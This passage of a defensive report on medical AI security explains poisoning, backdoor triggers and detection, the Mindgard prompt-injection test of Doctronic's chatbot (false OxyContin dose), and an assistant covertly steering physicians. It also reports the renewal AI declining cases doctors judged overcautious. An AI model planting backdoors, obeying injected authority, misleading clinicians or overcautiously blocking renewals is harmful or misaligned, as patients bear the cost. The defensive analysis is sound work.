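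A hospital could not use standard benchmarks to detect poisoning, because it would have no clean copy of the model to compare. Yang and colleagues used three medical question sets to compare GPT-4o after clean and poisoned fine-tuning, and concluded that performance was at the same level. That was broadly true, since the scan attack did not reduce accuracy and most other drops were small. But the vaccine attack lowered one score from 73.6% to 69.9%, and the drug attack lowered another from 67.7% to 61.2%. Both drops exceed three standard errors, so they are probably real.

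Poisoned versions of Llama-3.3 had larger changes in their parameters than clean versions. Checking for these changes could help detect poisoning, but it also requires a reference to show whether a model's values are unusually large. Shrinking the largest values cut the success rate of the X-ray attack from 100% to 72% and had less effect on other attacks.

Rewording the input worked better at first, lowering the success of poisoned fine-tuning by an average of 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama-3.3. But when the attacker included reworded inputs in the fine-tuning data, the reduction shrank to 10 points for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama-3.3.

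### Editing a stored fact

Earlier research took a more direct route. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed about 1.1% of a model's parameters to insert false medical facts, 1,025 of which they tested. The method treats one layer of the model as a memory. A list of numbers $k$ represents a subject such as insulin, and a table of parameters $W$ converts it into another list, $Wk$, that carries what the model associates with it. To replace this with a false association $v^*$, the simplest edit is

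$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. For a different subject $k'$, the output changes only in proportion to the overlap between $k$ and $k'$, so unrelated facts stay almost the same.

The edited models gave the false answers even to reworded questions, and their general ability to predict text did not change. Han and colleagues concluded that the false facts had become part of the models' internal knowledge. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) disputes this, based on tests of whether implanted facts affect related reasoning and survive a direct challenge. Edits of this kind did poorly, while training on invented documents that supported the fact often succeeded, unless the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

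An attacker with access to the model's parameters would therefore probably do better to fine-tune it. The early work did show how a tampered model might spread. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes how the makers of PoisonGPT edited an open model and put it on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it.

### Planted claims and ordinary misinformation

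The web contained many false medical claims before anyone tried to poison a model, and even PubMed includes papers that recommend outdated treatments. A false claim affects training the same way whether its writer lied or was mistaken.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on real Facebook posts falsely claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the figure 183. Similarly, a developer who searched a medical model's answers for one wrong dose might miss answers that describe high doses as safe more generally.

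Deliberately poisoned text can be hard to recognise because it imitates ordinary posts. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit data-poisoning group with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups write false text as personal stories. Even a known fabrication can be hard to trace to training data. A Swedish researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, and Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT might have suggested it to people with sore eyes. But chatbots also search the web while answering, so this doesn't prove that the claim came from training.

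Text hidden in a page's code is strong evidence of intent to deceive, since people who believe a claim have no reason to hide it. A sudden burst of similar comments on unrelated sites is weaker evidence, because rumours spread that way too. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating new comments as higher risk. This would catch some planted text without requiring the developer to judge intent.

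Some remedies work equally well against planted and accidental false claims, including checks on the model's answers and extra training on correct information. But an attacker can respond to defenses. Adding accurate articles about a drug reduces the share of false ones, but an attacker can publish more. Attackers can also test their text against public filters before posting it. Finding one planted claim is a reason to look for others from the same source, which requires records of where the data came from.

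Removing the false text does not repair a model that has already learned it. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a poisoned model on text that left out the affected countries, its false answers about their capitals rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals corrected the answers but not always the decisions that depended on them. Tian and Rizoiu tested those decisions with a game in which a fixed program uses the model's yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cities. One corrected model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, yet the program chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With a clean model given the same extra training, the program chose correctly 88.4% of the time.

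In that experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as planted web text normally would, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. A supplier that has corrected a false claim about a drug that a model had learned should still retest the model's treatment recommendations as well as its answers about the drug.

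## Hidden triggers learned from poisoned training data

A backdoor is harder to notice than a planted false claim. Anyone who asks about the subject of the claim may notice the error, but a model with a backdoor works normally unless the input contains the attacker's trigger.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose an insider at a hospital wants a pneumonia detector to miss certain cases.

1. The insider takes some X-rays that show pneumonia, adds a small mark to the corner of each one and labels them "normal". The mark is the trigger and "normal" is the target.
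2. These poisoned pairs of image and label enter the training set with many thousands of ordinary ones.
3. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to match all the labels. Nothing in the patients' lungs explains why the marked X-rays have the label "normal", but the mark does, so the model learns to answer "normal" when it sees the mark.
4. The developer tests the model on new X-rays. None of them has the mark, and the model does well.
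5. Once the model is in daily use, the insider adds the mark to a patient's X-ray, and the model reports no pneumonia.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which proposes a way to remove unknown backdoors, writes an input with the trigger $t$ added as $g(x,t)$, and the attacker's chosen answer as $y^*$. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(m_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(m_\theta(g(x,t)),\,y^*\big)$$

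The developer's software has a single list of examples and can't tell which sum each one belongs to. The attacker wants both sums to be small, and so has two goals:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=P\big(m(x)=y\big)\qquad\quad \text{attack success}=P\big(m(g(x,t))=y^*\mid y\neq y^*\big)$$

An attacker needs the model to stay accurate on inputs without the trigger, because the developer may otherwise reject it, and to respond to the trigger often enough for the backdoor to be useful. These goals conflict little, because a large model can easily learn one rule for inputs with the trigger and another for the rest. The exception is the number of poisoned examples, since adding more usually makes the attack more reliable but also makes it more likely that someone will find one.

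An attacker needs fewer poisoned examples if the trigger is rare. Planted false claims, such as the vaccine articles in Alber and colleagues' experiment, have to compete with true claims in the training data. But if nobody else uses the trigger, every example that contains it comes from the attacker, however much clean data the training set includes.

*GradSentry* (2026) lists odd words, fixed sentences, grammatical patterns and writing styles as possible triggers. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is an emotional tone, and the attacker is an outside supplier who provides a small part of the fine-tuning data and has no other access. An upset patient could set off such a backdoor by accident.

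### The number of poisoned documents

Larger models train on more text, and earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of it. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

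The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The main models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

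| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of poisoned data fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked about equally well. The pattern was the same when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

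Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and a clinician would notice it at once. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier research found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

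Backdoors can also fade with further training on clean data. In another experiment, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The attack's success rate started near 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

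Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this, with a backdoor that made an agent take a harmful action on the user's computer. The backdoor survived three stages of clean training and worked more often in larger models, up to the largest they tried (4 billion parameters). Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal it. But their main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times the number in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. An ordinary-looking trigger also worked far better than a strange one, so rarity isn't the only thing that matters. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant a dangerous behaviour in a finished clinical assistant.

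### Backdoors in medical models

The clearest medical evidence concerns image models that compare a picture with short descriptions, such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia", and choose the closest match. A hospital with few labelled images can adapt such a model through prompt learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and tunes only the prompt, a short list of numbers that goes in front of each description. The prompt is a small file that people can share online.

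In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored prompts for four medical models on six sets of X-rays and tissue images. They used 32 images per class and poisoned 5% of the training data. The trigger combined a very faint pattern across the image with a small patch in one corner. The table shows six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and images | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success |
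|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC chest X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| BioMedCLIP, pneumonia X-rays | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| PLIP, bowel-cancer tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| QuiltNet, digestive-system tissue | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

In eleven of the twelve combinations, the backdoor reduced clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. The drop was larger for MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, and a developer with a clean prompt for comparison would probably notice it.

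A prompt and trigger made for MedCLIP worked almost as well on BioMedCLIP, although transfer in the other direction was much weaker. A hospital that downloads a tampered prompt may therefore be at risk even if it uses a different model from the attacker's. But the attacker must still add the trigger to a patient's image, which requires the same access to the file as the image attacks described earlier.

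The evidence from clinical notes is older and weaker. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in four small language models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, a public research database. The trigger produced the attacker's prediction 88–91% of the time. On notes without the trigger, the backdoored models' AUC stayed within 0.03 of the original models'. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived.

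The attacker in that study poisoned the data and also changed the training procedure so that parts of the model would concentrate on the trigger. An insider who can only edit notes could not change the training procedure.

The 90.3% success rate for a backdoor that changed predictions from "death" to "alive" is also hard to interpret, because only 359 of the 3,107 test cases were deaths. The model was 89.5% accurate on clean notes, so it made about 326 errors. If nearly all of those errors were missed deaths, the model would have predicted survival for about 91% of the dying patients without any trigger. The reverse attack, from "alive" to "death", also succeeded 90.3% of the time and is much better evidence that the trigger works, because ordinary errors could affect at most 12% of the survivors.

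Models trained on DNA sequences can also learn backdoors. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained two kinds of these models from scratch on data in which up to about 1–2% of the sequences were poisoned. No trigger worked when the poisoned share was below about 0.35%, and most worked reliably before it reached 1%.

One trigger never worked in one of the models. It ended in a piece of DNA that appeared about 31 million times in the training data, compared with about 27,000 poisoned examples, so the model kept producing the ordinary continuations. This fits the earlier argument about rare triggers and is a reason not to treat 250 as a universal number.

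Koilakos and colleagues also fine-tuned a larger model on sequences from ClinVar, a public database that laboratories consult when they interpret a patient's genetic test. The backdoor worked 11.8% of the time when they poisoned 860 of 50,000 sequences and 76.0% of the time when they poisoned 1,720. It never activated on sequences without the trigger. The triggered output was a meaningless run of one DNA letter, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about wrong test results.

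Mislabelling data without a trigger took far more effort. In a classifier for variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, flipping 10% of the labels for one region of the gene lowered the AUC for that region only from 0.849 to 0.826. Making the classifier do worse than guessing required flipping more than 80% of the region's labels.

### Estimates for hospitals

Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI. They took this range from other researchers' experiments, most of which used general text, everyday photographs or simulations. For example, their table gives 250–500 samples for "clinical documentation and diagnosis", but the study behind that row used standard language datasets.

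The range is reasonable evidence that small attacks can work, but it doesn't establish how many poisoned samples an attack on a hospital system would need. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, and the ClinVar backdoor was still unreliable with 860 sequences.

Their estimates of how long a backdoor would go unnoticed vary even more, from 3–6 months for a scheduling agent to 3–5 years for a system that allocates donor organs. The differences come from assumptions about how soon someone would notice unusual outcomes. A hospital could still use the estimates to decide which systems to check first.

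### Training shared between hospitals

Hospitals that can't pool their records can train a model together through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the changes in the parameters, $\Delta_k$, to a central server. In the simplest version, the server averages the changes from all $K$ hospitals:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

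In a federated system of 50 hospitals, each one has a fiftieth of the influence. But a malicious hospital can directly alter the changes it sends to the server, without poisoning any images, and make them larger. The server can respond with a robust average, which limits or discards unusual contributions. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which attackers evaded such rules by keeping their changes within the normal range. They list robust averaging as the primary defence for federated systems but also call it inadequate against sophisticated attackers, so a hospital group shouldn't rely on it alone.

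Pooling data can also make poisoned data harder to detect. In one example, one of 50 hospitals contributes 250 poisoned images along with 20,000 genuine ones. The poisoned images make up 0.025% of the million pooled images, but about 1.2% of that hospital's contribution. A check at the hospital is therefore much more likely to find them, unless the attacker runs it.

In federated learning, the central server never sees the images, so it can't do the check itself. Privacy law also makes it harder to look for suspicious patterns across patients. Abtahi and colleagues say that the US health privacy law HIPAA and Europe's GDPR both allow security monitoring under certain conditions, but that most institutions avoid large searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. A hospital would need a formal monitoring protocol and a documented legal basis. Abtahi and colleagues regard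 these as practical hurdles that can be overcome.

### Finding a backdoor

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who changed it. Once someone finds a poisoned example, the developer can use the record to trace everything else from the same source, train a second model without that data and compare the two models. The record doesn't reveal poisoning by itself, and images poisoned by an insider would have a genuine origin.

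A developer with access to the data can also filter it before training. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, look for words that push a model unusually hard towards one label. They first train a small temporary model, which gives each label $c$ a score $f_c$. The influence of a word $w$ in an example $x$ is the change in that score when the software deletes the word:

$$f_c(x)-f_c(x\text{ without }w)$$

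The software averages this influence over all examples with label $c$ that contain the word. It then removes the examples containing the most influential words, and the developer trains the final model on the rest. This increased training time by about a quarter.

Afane and colleagues tested the filter on two medical backdoors triggered by ordinary words. In one, the word "fever" made a diagnostic model favour hypertension. In the other, questions about eyesight made a chatbot recommend a particular clinic. The filter reduced the fever attack's success rate from 69–96% to 25–31%, depending on the model, and the referral attack's from 31–100% to 0–52%.

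Even a 25% success rate would be serious with such a common trigger, though so many wrong diagnoses might also reveal the backdoor. The filter worked less well when the trigger was a writing style. In tests on general text, those backdoors still worked 42–67% of the time. The developer must also know which label the attacker is targeting or repeat the search for every label. In medicine, the most influential words are often real symptoms, so the filter may delete good examples. Afane and colleagues did not test the filter against attackers who knew about it.

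An investigator without the training data can search the finished model for a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model's parameters with those of the public model it came from. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates a score $s$ for how strongly fine-tuning changed the parameters that respond to that token. It then compares $s$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same token's scores in a few clean fine-tuned models:

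$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The search takes the token with the highest $z$, among tens of thousands of candidates, as the most likely part of the trigger. This token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when the attacker trained the model to keep this score low, the search failed every time and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most about half a billion parameters.

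Other searches run the suspect model, including one cited by Khilar that found 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. Lyu built detectors based partly on the finding that a trigger word draws an unusual share of a backdoored model's attention (*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, 2025).

No search can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Cryptographers have proved that someone who builds certain kinds of network can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. These proofs assume that the attacker sets the model's parameters directly, as a dishonest supplier could, so they may not apply to an insider who can only poison the training data.

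Abtahi and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a different approach in which a hospital runs several unrelated models on the same cases and looks for unusual patterns of disagreement. This could reveal a backdoor that affects a whole demographic group, but a rarely used one would be hard to detect. They say expert radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases. If the models did the same, 10,000 cases would produce 300 to 500 disagreements, and that number would typically vary by about 20 by chance. An attacker who used the trigger on ten patients would add at most ten disagreements, which is within that variation.

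If the models don't share a tampered base model, a disagreement between them could still prompt a doctor to look again at one of those ten patients, which may be the more useful result.

### Removing a backdoor

The most reliable remedy is to retrain from a trusted base model without the poisoned data, but the developer has to know which data and base models to trust. Further training on clean data takes less compute but is less reliable. It gradually weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor but did not remove Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

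Khan and colleagues designed a repair for backdoored prompts. They train a new prompt on a small set of clean images and push it away from the suspect one so that it doesn't learn the same faulty solution. On COVID-19 X-rays, the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 5.1% for MedCLIP, but only from 100% to 54.4% for BioMedCLIP. For QuiltNet on images of digestive-system tissue, it fell only from 82.0% to 66.4%.

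Some of the remaining attack successes may be ordinary errors, because an inaccurate model sometimes picks the attacker's label by chance. This probably explains little of the 54.4%, since the repaired BioMedCLIP was right on 83.4% of clean images. Blurring or compressing the images generally worked less well than the repair, and one method of scrambling pixels made some attacks more successful. Khan and colleagues left testing against attackers who know about the repair to future work.

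### What a buyer can check

A hospital usually buys a finished product and never sees the training data. Testing the product on the hospital's own clean cases would almost certainly miss a trigger, so the hospital needs other checks. Which checks it can run depends on what the supplier provides.

| What the buyer has | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's records | Where the base model and data came from, and who could change the labels | Poison from a trusted source, or false records |
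| The model file | Whether it matches the original publisher's file; a trigger search against the base model | A backdoor planted by the publisher, or one designed to evade the search |
| Permission to run tests | The same cases with and without likely triggers; separate results for each patient group and referring clinic | A trigger that nobody thought to try |
| A second, independent product | Cases on which the two disagree | A fault that both products share |
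| Stored inputs and outputs | A search of past cases once a trigger becomes known | Harm that happens before then |

Testing likely triggers is easiest for images. A tester can add corner marks, scanner labels or clinic logos to a set of scans and count how many of the model's answers change. For text, the tester could try templates, unusual abbreviations and different writing styles, but can't cover every phrase.

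Testers may be able to find some backdoors without guessing the exact trigger. When Koilakos and colleagues changed one letter of a DNA trigger, the altered trigger still worked 26–86% of the time. But in Souly and colleagues' language models, phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect, so a tester would have had to guess it almost exactly.

If the hospital uses the model over the internet, it can't inspect the model file, and the supplier may replace the model without telling anyone. The hospital would then have to ask for the results of the supplier's file checks and repeat its trigger tests after every update.

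## From a manipulated output to a harmed patient

An attack that changes a model's answer can harm a patient only if a person or software acts on that answer. Other people or programs may catch the error first.

In the referral-letter example, the assistant's summary recommends ibuprofen for a woman who takes warfarin. The error could reach her in four steps.

1. The surgeon reads the summary. She may know that the two drugs are dangerous together, or she may open the original letter and doubt the "new protocol" it mentions.
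2. She pastes the summary into her note and files it. The hospital can limit the damage by linking each AI-written recommendation to the document it came from, so that anyone who discovers the false letter can also find the copies.
3. A doctor or an agent drafts an order for ibuprofen. The ordering software can compare it with the woman's medication list and warn about the interaction, provided the list comes from the pharmacy and not from the AI's summary.
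4. A pharmacist dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it to her. Either of them can question the order, and so can the patient. After that, staff can only watch for bleeding and treat it.

The chance of harm is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{wrong answer})\times P(\text{order}\mid\text{wrong answer})\times P(\text{drug given}\mid\text{order})\times P(\text{injury}\mid\text{drug given})$$

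Most of the experiments described so far measured only the first factor. The other factors depend on how independent the checks are. As with the panels of models described earlier, a surgeon and a pharmacist who both rely on the same false note may make the same mistake, in which case the second check adds little.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a medical chatbot and offers video visits with its own doctors. On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that Doctronic's AI would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

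The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets terms for renewing prescriptions with AI. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health, and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

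Doctors become less involved as the pilot proceeds. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review each renewal afterwards. From then on, they review a monthly sample of 5–10%.

Mindgard, a London firm that sells security testing for AI, began attacking Doctronic's public chatbot three days after the announcement. When the testers gave it fake announcements from health authorities, the chatbot repeated false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. It also accepted a new "standard" dose of the opioid OxyContin, 30 mg every 12 hours, which is triple the typical level for most adults, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

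The false dose then appeared in the kind of consultation note that Doctronic sends to a doctor before a video visit. A doctor would have seen it as the AI's recommendation, with no sign that the patient had planted it. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* adds that the system stored the note and supplied it to the chatbot as medical history in later conversations.

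Mindgard used its own test accounts, requested no prescriptions and did not affect any real patient's consultation. It sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January. Doctronic's support desk closed the case two days later, and closed it again on 29 January after Mindgard wrote that the problem remained. Mindgard published its report on 3 March.

### The company's and the state's replies

Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot and that the Utah system was built differently. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, accepted that a chatbot can be prompted to produce unsafe text, but said that the text could not authorise a prescription or change the code that controls renewals. Mindgard's founder answered that his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

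If the safeguards work as Pavelle and the state describe them, several of them would each have stopped the OxyContin prescription. Other errors are still possible.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No controlled drugs | Any renewal of OxyContin | A harmful renewal of another drug |
| A fixed list of about 190 drugs | Any drug not on the list | A listed drug that no longer suits the patient |
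| Renewal at the existing dose only | A tripled dose | A dose that has become too high because the patient's kidneys have weakened |
| A check against prescription records | An invented prescription | A drug that a doctor has stopped but the database still shows as active |
| Approval by a doctor | Any error the doctor notices | Errors the doctor misses, and most errors once doctors review only a sample |

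About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its own assessment in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It acknowledged that a third-party red-team report, presumably Mindgard's, had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage". But it concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevented the unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs.

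The conclusion about average risk applies to typical users, not attackers. The hard stops are a better answer to Mindgard because they should work whatever the user types.

### What the Mindgard test showed

Mindgard showed that the public chatbot would accept false medical authority and include the result in a note for a doctor. This is evidence only about the first factor in the formula above, the wrong answer. Mindgard did not show that a doctor would have followed the note, that a pharmacy would have received an order, or that the same attack would work on the Utah system. The pilot's rules also excluded OxyContin, the most alarming example.

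The replies have a similar gap, because they describe how the pilot should resist an attack but give no results from attacking it. Pavelle told Axios that the company does ongoing adversarial testing, but didn't say what it had found. The missing experiment would run invented patients through the pilot system, send the renewals to a dummy pharmacy, and count those that a careful doctor would have refused.

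Such an experiment should concentrate on drugs the system is allowed to renew, a list that included the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Suppose a patient on apixaban has developed a bleeding ulcer. The drug is on the list, the dose is unchanged and the prescription is real, so no fixed rule prevents the renewal. The AI has to detect the bleeding from the patient's answers. An injection might make it ignore those answers, and a patient who wants to avoid an appointment could lie.

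In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised a related objection and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it will not apply once the AI can send prescriptions before a doctor has seen them.

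The following month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed tighter limits. Doctronic would have to stop renewing flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeats. Before each renewal of the three blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent use of drugs such as ibuprofen, and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also need recent laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. The laboratory results are the strongest protection, because they don't depend on the patient's honesty or the AI's judgement.

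The memorandum also recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records. For honest patients, these would show a recent diagnosis or a stopped drug that a prescription database can miss. But the records include letters and notes from other clinics, which are the usual route for indirect injection. Sharing them would therefore give attackers a new way to manipulate the software, unless it treats the imported text as untrusted.

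Another dispute was over who is responsible for harm. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability and that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since proposed deleting the company's malpractice waiver. It also wants to lift the cap on damages for renewal decisions, which was the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

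By July, the state had removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to Perrone's (2026) Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* In August the pilot was still in its first phase. By then the state had begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

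### Doctors as a safeguard

Doctors who review an AI's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, 58% of the model's actively harmful recommendations reached the final documentation, even though nobody was trying to make the bad advice convincing.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 225 physicians were given anonymised neurocritical-care cases and an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to support correct decisions in one condition and harmful ones in the other. The physicians made harmful decisions at 2% of the targeted points with the helpful version and at 49% with the harmful one, and clinical experience did not clearly protect them. Of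 the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant.

The Utah pilot has published figures on doctors' reviews in ordinary use. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

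The second figure is lenient because a second opinion can only raise it. Suppose the AI recommended unsuitable renewals and each doctor had an even chance of approving each one. The first doctor would approve half, and the second would approve half of those the first rejected, so 75% of them would count as appropriate. The doctors also work for Doctronic, and though they may be careful, high agreement could come from either a good AI or undemanding reviewers. Doctronic could find out which by adding deliberately unsuitable renewals to the doctors' queue and counting how many they reject.

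In the other 28% of cases, the AI declined to renew, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would spare patients some needless delays but could make the system easier to manipulate into approving a bad renewal. The company should therefore repeat any attack tests afterwards.

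A reviewing doctor who sees only the AI's note can judge whether it is consistent, but not whether it left something out. Mindgard found that Doctronic's doctors were available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which leaves little time to study a note before the call. Doctronic also advertises that its treatment plans match those of doctors 99.2% of the time, and a doctor who believes that has less reason to look for a mistake.

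Pharmacists provide a second check. Utah's agreement requires a label on each AI-generated renewal, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor. A pharmacist could spot a dangerous combination of drugs, but a normal dose of apixaban would look fine to one who doesn't know about the patient's ulcer.

Doctors don't always review ordinary renewals closely either. The state's memorandum describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with limited review of recent test results. So the AI could be as safe as current practice for honest patients, even if its reviewers miss some errors. The comparison is less favourable to the AI when patients deliberately attack it, because a trick that works once could work for every patient who learns it, while a trick that fools one busy doctor may fail on the next.

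The timing of the review also changes what it can prevent. A doctor who reviews a renewal beforehand can stop it. A doctor who reviews it afterwards can only call the patient, who may already be taking the drug. In the third phase, doctors would see a random 5–10% of renewals. If $s$ is the sampled share and an attack produces $k$ bad renewals, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

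$$1-(1-s)^k$$

For a single bad renewal that is 5–10%. For ten it is 40–65%, and the doctor still has to recognise the problem.

Even the plan for the second phase is uncertain. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a review of a 10% sample, while the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for 1,000 patients. If sampling began in the second phase, nine out of ten renewals would go without a doctor's review much earlier than the agreement allows.

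### Permissions for agents

A manipulated agent can only do what its permissions allow. Security engineers therefore follow the principle of least privilege, giving each program access only to the data and actions its task requires.

Excessive permissions can cause harm without an attacker. In 2024, an AI meeting assistant joined a call between hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) recounts this case and warns that an agent with broad access could also change passwords or modify doctors' orders.

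Sean Kelly of the security company Imprivata, quoted by Bettelheim, proposes credentials that let an agent perform one task for a limited time. An agent that summarises a patient's history might be allowed to read only that patient's record, for ten minutes. A false letter in the record could still distort the summary, but it could not make the agent search other patients' files the next day.

Hospitals can't limit agents they don't know about. In an Imprivata survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. Imprivata sells security products, so it has an interest in the result, but even a much lower figure would be a problem.

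*Why Trust Your Agent?* also tested the benefit of tighter permissions. The experiment used five commercial models, most of them small, to write hospital reports on invented patients, some of whom had suspected COVID-19. In the original design, a single agent had all the data and tools. The redesign split the work between agents with separate tasks, and ordinary software blocked each agent from using tools that were not on its list. The redesign also added an injection detector and assembled the prompts on the server, where users could not edit them.

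| Attacker's aim | Attacks on each design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
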